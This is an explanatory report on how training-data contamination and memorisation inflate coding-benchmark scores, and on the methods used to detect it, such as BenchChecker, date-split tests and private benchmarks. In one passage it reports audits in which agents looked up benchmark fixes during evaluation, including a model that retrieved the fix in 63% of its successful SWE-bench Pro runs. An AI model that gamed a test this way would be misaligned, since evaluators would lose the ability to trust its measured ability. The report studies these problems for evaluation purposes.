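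In one Django task, an agent went straight to the right file in the original repository and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised one, it took 217 actions to arrive at the same patch. Across the benchmark, more than 80% of the extra actions were for finding, reading or trying out code, and the rest were for editing and testing.

These results support the claim that training on the repositories raises SWE-bench scores. They don't show that recall of the fixes raises them, because a model that had learned Django only from its manual would also do worse when every name changed. Knowledge of Django is useful in a model chosen to work on Django, but a score that depends on it is too optimistic for a company that wants a model to work on its own private code.

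### How developers screen for memorisation

OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores, and it recommends that other developers stop too. It now reports SWE-bench Pro and favours tests that experts write privately. For benchmarks that have to be public, it suggests protecting the files with passwords and filtering training data strictly for canary strings, though neither measure would keep the original pull requests out of the training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still reports results on 484 of the tasks, using a setup that the research group upgraded in the same month as OpenAI's announcement.

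Anthropic continued to report scores but began to screen for memorised answers. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that a Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that it was memorised. The model looks for code copied word for word and distinctive comments, and discounts similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then recalculates the scores without the suspicious tasks, using a range of probability thresholds. *Section 6*, another summary of the card, reports that scores stayed stable at every threshold and that Mythos Preview remained ahead of earlier models.

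This is good evidence that verbatim recitation does not explain the lead, but it is a weak test of how much exposure helped overall. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks and the screen removes 50, all of them solved. The score falls from 80% to 350/450, or 77.8%. It would fall by the same amount whether the model had recited those 50 answers or worked them out, so a stable score does not show which it did. The screen would also miss a case like `edit_only`, where a model remembers one crucial name and writes the rest itself.

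Anthropic wrote new versions of the questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about reading charts, which let it directly measure how models perform without prior exposure to the questions. *Section 6* reports that every model did slightly better on the new versions than on the originals. Nobody has published an equivalent set of new bugs matched in difficulty to those in SWE-bench.

Developers don't always publish the full results of their memorisation screens. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote to the results in Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. According to the footnote, memorisation screens flagged some of the SWE-bench problems, and the improvement over Opus 4.6 holds without them. The headline score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro included the flagged problems, and Anthropic did not identify them or give the score without them. In another account of the footnote,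 the headline numbers exclude the flagged problems, but this appears to be a mistake.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, has its own screen for recalled solutions. Experts wrote new task descriptions, but the refactoring tasks, which ask a model to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, still come from real pull requests. For every refactoring solution that passed, Raghavendra and colleagues computed the Jaccard similarity between the lines it added and the lines the gold patch added. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For test-writing tasks, it was 0.08 to 0.11. They conclude that the models were not reciting gold patches, but acknowledge that this does not rule out contamination.

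An average similarity of 0.51 doesn't rule out recitation, because it could include a cluster of recited solutions with a similarity close to 1. Refactoring can also produce high similarity without recitation, since moving a function to another file adds the same lines whoever does it. A more useful screen would count the solutions above a high threshold and compare that count with the results for tasks newer than the model.

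Raghavendra and colleagues also chose repositories with copyleft licences, which they expected developers to leave out of training data, though Popescu's findings suggest that this gives limited protection.

An agent with internet access or the repository's full history can look up the fix during the test, so a patch that matches the gold patch may not come from training. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, which found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of them. Raghavendra and colleagues removed the history from their repositories and searched the agents' actions for attempted lookups. They found attempts in four of 210 runs, all of which failed. A screen that compares only the finished patches would count a successful lookup as memorisation.

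## Dates, repository histories and private code as evidence

A model can't have trained on code that did not exist when its developer stopped collecting data, so researchers can test it on problems newer than its training cutoff. For older problems, they can use a repository's public history to work out whether the fix was in the files a developer would have collected. They can also test the model on code the developer should not have had, such as a company's private code. All these methods work on closed models, because they require only the model's answers and some knowledge of where the code came from.

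### Scores before and after the cutoff

The simplest test for overlap compares a model's scores on benchmark problems dated before and after the model's training cutoff. This requires a steady supply of new problems. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) describes two "live" benchmarks that provide them, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench-Live. LiveCodeBench's contest problems suit this test because contestants first see them on a known date.

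A lower score on newer problems is evidence of exposure only if those problems are no harder than the older ones. A second model with an earlier cutoff can serve as a control. In this invented example, one model's cutoff is the end of 2023 and the other's is the end of 2024.

| Model | 2024 problems | 2025 problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at the end of 2023 | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
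| Cutoff at the end of 2024 | 65% | 45% | −20 points |

Neither year's problems could have been in the older model's training data, so its 10-point fall suggests that the 2025 problems are harder. The newer model fell by 20 points, and exposure to the 2024 problems could explain the other 10 or so. This estimate holds only if harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is much stronger.

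Small samples also make it hard to detect changes between years. If each year has 100 problems and a model solves about half of them, the margin of error on the change in its solve rate is about 14 points. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 770 problems per year.

Training cutoffs are also inexact. A developer may publish the cutoff for pre-training and then fine-tune on newer data, or publish no cutoff at all. For GitHub issues, the date of the fix, rather than the date the issue was opened, shows whether the model could have seen the answer. An issue can stay open for years, so a model may have trained on the description of a bug whose fix came after the cutoff.

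New code can contain old code. Allamanis warned of this problem when data is split by date, and Wu, He and colleagues (2026) measured it in *BenchChecker* while testing a method for detecting which repositories a model has seen. The method wrongly flagged some repositories created after the cutoff, and 90.3% of these errors came from reused code. For example, one flagged business application had copied its basic structure from older Java projects.

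### Benchmarks that keep adding new issues

*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that keeps turning new GitHub issues into tasks. The benchmark's team runs every model itself, with the same simple agent and prompts, so differences in score do not come from different tools. Its leaderboard highlights in red any result that includes tasks older than the model's release. The release date is a cautious choice because it comes after the training cutoff, and developers always announce it.

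The SWE-rebench results for February 2026 cover issues filed between January 2 and March 1 in 46 repositories. The top six models were nearly six points apart, according to the news report *SWE-rebench February Results*, compared with 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the top six all scored around 80%. The report presents the wider gap as a clue to how some models got their scores on the older benchmark.

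A simpler explanation is that scores bunch together near a benchmark's ceiling, and flawed tests lower that ceiling on SWE-bench Verified. The same six models would probably spread out on any harder set of tasks, even if none had seen either benchmark. Better evidence would be a model that falls well behind on the newer benchmark, by more than chance would explain, compared with models that had similar scores on the older one.

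The February scores are also hard to compare with those from earlier months. The team stopped giving models worked demonstrations and removed the limit of 80 steps per task, so a model could have scored higher simply because it was allowed more steps.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduces SWE-bench-Live. An agent called RepoLaunch sets up each repository so that its tests run, and the pipeline runs them to check the fix. Models scored considerably lower on these tasks than on fixed benchmarks, especially when the fix changed several files or the codebase was large. The paper presents the low scores as a sign of the models' real limits on new problems, but they don't measure the effect of exposure, because large codebases and fixes across several files are difficult whether or not a model has seen the answer.

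Refreshed benchmarks also become outdated quickly. An issue from February 2026 is a fair test for a model with a 2025 cutoff but may be in the training data of a model released at the end of 2026.

### BenchChecker's test for repositories

New issues do not help in judging the scores models already have on old ones. Wu and colleagues' BenchChecker tries to identify which tasks in an existing benchmark a model has seen. It relies on model developers' habit of collecting a recent version of each repository. If a repository is in the training data and its files still contained the fix at the cutoff, the fix is probably in the training data too.

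To see how common this is, Wu and colleagues searched The Stack v2, the successor to The Stack, for the fixes from six benchmarks. The last column gives the share of fixes that were no longer in the repository at the cutoff but were still in the dataset, usually in an old copy or fork.

| Benchmark | Bugs | Repositories in The Stack v2 | Fixes in The Stack v2 | Fixes only in older code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
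| SWE-bench Verified (Python) | 500 | 100% | 78.9% | 3.2% |
| BugsInPy (Python) | 500 | 100% | 67.0% | 3.3% |
| BugSwarm (Python) | 170 | 85.2% | 77.0% | 3.5% |
| Multi-SWE-bench (Java) | 128 | 100% | 62.4% | 10.8% |
| Defects4J (Java) | 835 | 100% | 71.8% | 10.2% |
| GrowingBugs (Java) | 1,839 | 97.8% | 78.0% | 11.6% |

Zhou and colleagues found matches in the original Stack for only two of 483 Defects4J bugs. The Stack v2 is larger, but a difference this big suggests that their search also missed many fixes inside long files.

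When the training data is undisclosed, BenchChecker first tests whether the model has seen the repository.

1. It finds code that repeats within the repository, such as cloned blocks, licence notices or pairs of names that often appear together.
2. In each repeated piece, it picks a target word that is rare in other repositories and hard to guess from the code before it. A small language model estimates how hard.
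3. It gives the model the code up to the target and collects many continuations. If any of them contains the exact word, the query counts as a hit.
4. It compares the number of hits with the number expected for a repository that the model has not seen.

The program needs all three selection rules. In a test with StarCoder, it wrongly flagged 49% of unseen repositories without the rule about rare words, and 32% without the rule about hard-to-guess words. Without the rule about repetition, it found only 43% of the repositories in StarCoder's training data.

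The last step is a binomial test. Suppose each query has a probability p₀ of a hit when the model has not seen the repository. The probability of at least k hits in n queries is then

p = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × p₀^i × (1 − p₀)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n queries are hits. Take 20 queries, six hits and a base rate p₀ of 0.1. An unseen repository would give two hits on average.

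| Hits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.122 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.190 | 0.090 | 0.032 |

These add up to 0.989, so the probability of six or more hits is about 0.011. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the researcher would conclude that the model had seen the repository.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. Wu and colleagues found that a rate of about 0.08 worked best for Python and 0.2 for Java, where code is more regular and easier to guess. With six hits in 20, p is 0.004 at the Python rate but 0.20 at the Java rate, which is weak evidence at best. At the Java rate, p falls below 0.05 only with eight or more hits.

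The formula also assumes that the queries are independent. If four of the six hits come from copies of one licence notice, those four are little more evidence than a single hit. BenchChecker reduces this problem by removing near-duplicate queries. It also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words. This weighting is reasonable, but it means the calculation above only approximates what the program does.

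### Checking whether the fix survived

BenchChecker's second test looks for the fix in the cutoff snapshot, which is the last version of the repository before the cutoff. This test has four steps.

1. Remove comments from the fix and put the code in a standard format.
2. Use syntax trees to find the corresponding function in the snapshot.
3. Compare each line of the fix with the closest line there, using embeddings and a similarity threshold of 0.7. If every line passes, the fix counts as present.
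4. If the comparison is inconclusive, put the snapshot's version of the code into the faulty program and run the benchmark's tests. If they pass, the snapshot contains an equivalent fix.

This test can detect fixes that are too small for a membership test. One Astropy task in SWE-bench Verified changes one value on one line from `1` to `right`. A model's scores for the old and new versions of the code are almost the same, but the new line is easy to find in the snapshot. The test can fail when a project reorganises its code. In one Defects4J task, the fix adds a security check that the developers later moved to a separate class, leaving only a call to it in the original file.

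The patch test doesn't query the model, so it gives the same result for every model with the same cutoff. It estimates whether the fix was available to collect, not whether the model learned anything from it.

Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker on StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, and reported AUCs of around 0.9 and false positive rates of at most about 10%. Four membership inference methods scored around 0.5 on the same tasks.

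The paper states that all three models trained on The Stack v2, but StarCoder and CodeGen2 can't have. They came out in May 2023 and trained on the original Stack, while The Stack v2 contains code collected up to September of that year. The paper therefore counted some fixes as seen by models that never had access to them. StarCoder2 did train on The Stack v2, and its results are still good, with an AUC of 0.945 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.934 on BugSwarm and 0.919 on BugsInPy. Its AUC was lower on the Java benchmarks, at 0.850 on Defects4J and 0.838 on GrowingBugs.

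The repository test is less reliable than these figures suggest. Almost all the benchmark repositories were in The Stack v2, so Wu and colleagues added 100 newer repositories per language as unseen examples. The seen and unseen repositories therefore differ in age, a problem that also distorted the results of early membership tests. Even the plain loss score, which is barely better than guessing on matched text, reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 at recognising the Defects4J repositories. Pooling evidence over a whole repository may explain part of that success, and so may the age of the code. With StarCoder2, BenchChecker also wrongly flagged about 30% of the unseen repositories in two of the six comparisons.

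### Whether the remaining tasks are harder

Wu and colleagues then applied BenchChecker to 159 leaderboard submissions for SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. For models with no published cutoff, they assumed one three months before release. The repository test flagged every repository for every closed model, so only the patch test distinguished between tasks. For models in the Claude 4 family, the patch test flagged 326 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving 174.

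The paper's main result concerns medium-difficulty tasks, which on SWE-bench Verified are those that would take a programmer one to four hours. When Wu and colleagues kept only the unflagged tasks in this group, the success rates of all ten leading submissions fell by at least 20%. On the medium tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, the success rates of nine of the ten leading submissions fell by more than 20%.

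These are relative changes in small numbers. SWE-bench Verified has only 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour group, of which 21 or 25 remained, depending on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in an agent program called OpenHands, solved 14 of the 42 (33%) and six of the remaining 25 (24%), a relative drop of 28%. If it had solved two more of the 25, the drop would have almost disappeared. It solved eight of the 17 flagged tasks (47%), but the 23-point difference between the flagged and remaining tasks has a margin of error of about 29 points. The other submissions don't add much independent evidence, because they attempted the same tasks and many used the same models.

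The numbers are larger over the whole benchmark, but the unflagged tasks are harder on average. One-to-four-hour tasks make up 8.4% of SWE-bench Verified and 14.4% of the 174 tasks kept for Claude 4. To correct for this, the last column below weights each model's success rate on the unflagged tasks at each difficulty level by that level's share of the full benchmark. All figures are percentages.

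| Model and agent program | All 500 tasks | Unflagged tasks | Unflagged, original mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed with TRAE | 78.8 | 74.7 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 71.8 | 64.4 | 67.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with OpenHands | 70.4 | 62.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4, best submission | 22.4 | 12.9 | 15.0 |

The change in difficulty explains more than two-thirds of the fall for Doubao-Seed and more than a third for Claude 4 Sonnet. The rest could be due to exposure, but the tasks may also differ within each difficulty level.

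One likely difference is the length of the fix. The similarity check counts a fix as present only if every line has a match, so long fixes are more likely to fail it. If each line had a 95% chance of remaining unchanged, a two-line fix would remain intact 90% of the time and a 20-line fix only 36% of the time. The tests in the last step would recover some of the long fixes that the check missed, but the unflagged group would still tend to have longer fixes, which are harder to write. Code that a project keeps rewriting may also be harder to work on.

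A model may also have seen a fix that BenchChecker did not flag. Most of the fixes in both benchmarks date from before 2023, while most of the models have cutoffs in 2024 or later, so an unflagged fix was usually public for a while before someone changed or removed it. An older fork may still contain it, and the pull request still describes it. BenchChecker does not search for issues, discussions or release notes, so it would not detect the kind of knowledge that GPT-5.2 had of `edit_only`. For models trained on full commit histories, Wu and colleagues suggest dropping every task that comes from a flagged repository, which would remove all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

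The relative drop shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models generalise better. But losing the same number of points produces a larger relative drop when the starting score is low. The drop in percentage points declined much less regularly. It was 9.5 for GPT-4, 13.9 for GPT-4o, 7.4 for GPT-5 and 4.1 for Doubao-Seed.

A control model would help separate exposure from difficulty, as CodeGen-NL did for Riddell and colleagues. If a model whose training cutoff came before all the fixes also did worse on the unflagged tasks, those tasks would be harder for reasons other than exposure.

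The paper also shows that having trained on a fix is often not enough to solve the task. All ten leading submissions failed on the same 30 flagged tasks, and in 16 of these the usual problem was editing the wrong part of the code. One Django task needs a one-line change to the function `_get_timezone_name`, but a model changed a different time-zone function in another file.

### Code under restrictive licences

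A researcher can also look for code that model developers had a reason to leave out of training data, such as code under copyleft licences. In *The Heap*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2025) collected 38.7 million distinct files of such code from GitHub.

Because copyleft code still gets into training sets, Katzy and colleagues compared their files with five public datasets, including both versions of The Stack. They removed comments and spaces, hashed the files to find exact copies, and used MinHash with LSH to find near-duplicates at a Jaccard similarity above 0.7. They flagged the matches but left them in the dataset, so researchers have to filter them out before using it. The paper's sample entry is a Lisp file from a repository under the GPL, a strict copyleft licence. The file has an exact copy in The Stack v2, even though that dataset was supposed to contain only permissively licensed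 and unlicensed code.

Even after filtering, the collection is less suitable for models trained on the Pile. Katzy and colleagues could not check it for overlap with the Pile because the available copy of the Pile no longer records each file's programming language. The comparison also covers only whole files, so a function copied into a different file can remain.

Katzy and colleagues argue that their deduplication ensures that existing models have not trained on The Heap, but this claim is too strong for closed models. The Heap is now public, so later models may train on it. They hope that membership tests on whole datasets will eventually be able to detect this.

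### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from both public and private repositories. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, partly because OpenAI's probes had found recalled solutions much less often than on SWE-bench Verified. By July, OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation because many of the tasks were faulty.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, and these went through two separate reviews. AI agents ran the tests and studied failed attempts for the first review, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the total). Five experienced engineers examined each task for the second review, which found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some tests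 reject valid solutions or require details missing from the task description, while others let incomplete fixes pass.

By then, the best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is about 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have remembered details that the descriptions left out, but it could also have passed because the tests were lenient or because it looked up the fix. Low recall in February therefore doesn't mean that the later scores are accurate.

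### Grok 4.5 and Cursor's private code

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, tests models on its own benchmark, CursorBench. As *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains, the tasks come from requests that Cursor's engineers made to an agent while working on the company's internal code. The changes they then submitted serve as reference answers. Because the code is private, a web crawl can't collect it.

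Private code can still end up in training data. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, after training it with Cursor, which it had acquired, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, disclosed in a footnote that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Cursor said that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, that the exact effect was unclear, and that it had removed the data for future models. It left CursorBench out of the announcement's results.

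Grok 4.5 still appears on the CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard, with an asterisk. Cursor lists its best score as 66.7%, in seventh place and less than four points behind the leader. The snapshot may have contained the answers to some tasks or only the surrounding code, but familiar code alone can help considerably. When Chen and colleagues renamed the files and functions in SWE-bench repositories, scores fell by six to seven points. A drop of that size would move Grok 4.5 to around twentieth place, though nobody knows whether the snapshot raised its score that much.

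CursorBench 4.0, a later version of the benchmark, doesn't show how much the snapshot helped Grok 4.5, because Cursor does not list that model in the results. A lower score alone would not have shown this either, because the new tasks are much harder. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 model fell from 56.1% to 27.7% between the two versions.

A high score on a developer's own benchmark is not evidence of a leak. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that an earlier Cursor model scored 61.3% on CursorBench, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2%, although the Claude model did better on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. CursorBench runs models exactly as Cursor's product does, so a model built for that product may have an advantage even if it has never seen any of the code.

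### Canary strings and private tests

The random canary strings that can reveal exposure can also help prevent it, because developers can search for them before training and remove every document that contains one.

A canary string can help developers filter a benchmark out of training data, or help show that a model was trained on it, only if the string stays with the benchmark's text. Someone who posts a solution to a single problem, or translates a problem into another language, will usually leave it out. Filtering also depends on developers choosing to do it, and outsiders can't check whether they did. The string doesn't protect the original issues and source files, because they never contained it. A model that reproduces the string may have learned it from a web page about canary strings, so reproducing it doesn't prove that the model saw any test items.

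Private test sets give stronger protection because a crawler can't reach them. This protection lasts only as long as the code stays private, and it can fail when the company that owns the test also supplies training data, as Grok 4.5 shows. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers and relying on the developer's promise not to keep or train on them. Private code can match benchmark solutions by coincidence, as it did in Savenkov's data.

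Another option is to write new code for the test. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) describes 80 coding tasks, of which 34 come from real commits to open-source projects and 46 have no original code to copy. In 22 of the 46, the whole project is synthetic. The other 24 are new implementations of existing software, including four that convert programs from other languages into Python. No model can have memorised these exact files, but a model's training data may include the program that a new implementation is based on.

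Private tests are also harder to generalise from and to check. *REAP* (2026) describes a benchmark made from developers' sessions with a coding assistant in one company's repository, where the most common language is Hack. A score on it is useful to that company but may be a poor guide to performance on Python projects elsewhere. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro by reading their descriptions, tests and reference solutions. Outsiders could do the same with the public tasks, but if a fully private benchmark had as many faults, only its owner could find them.
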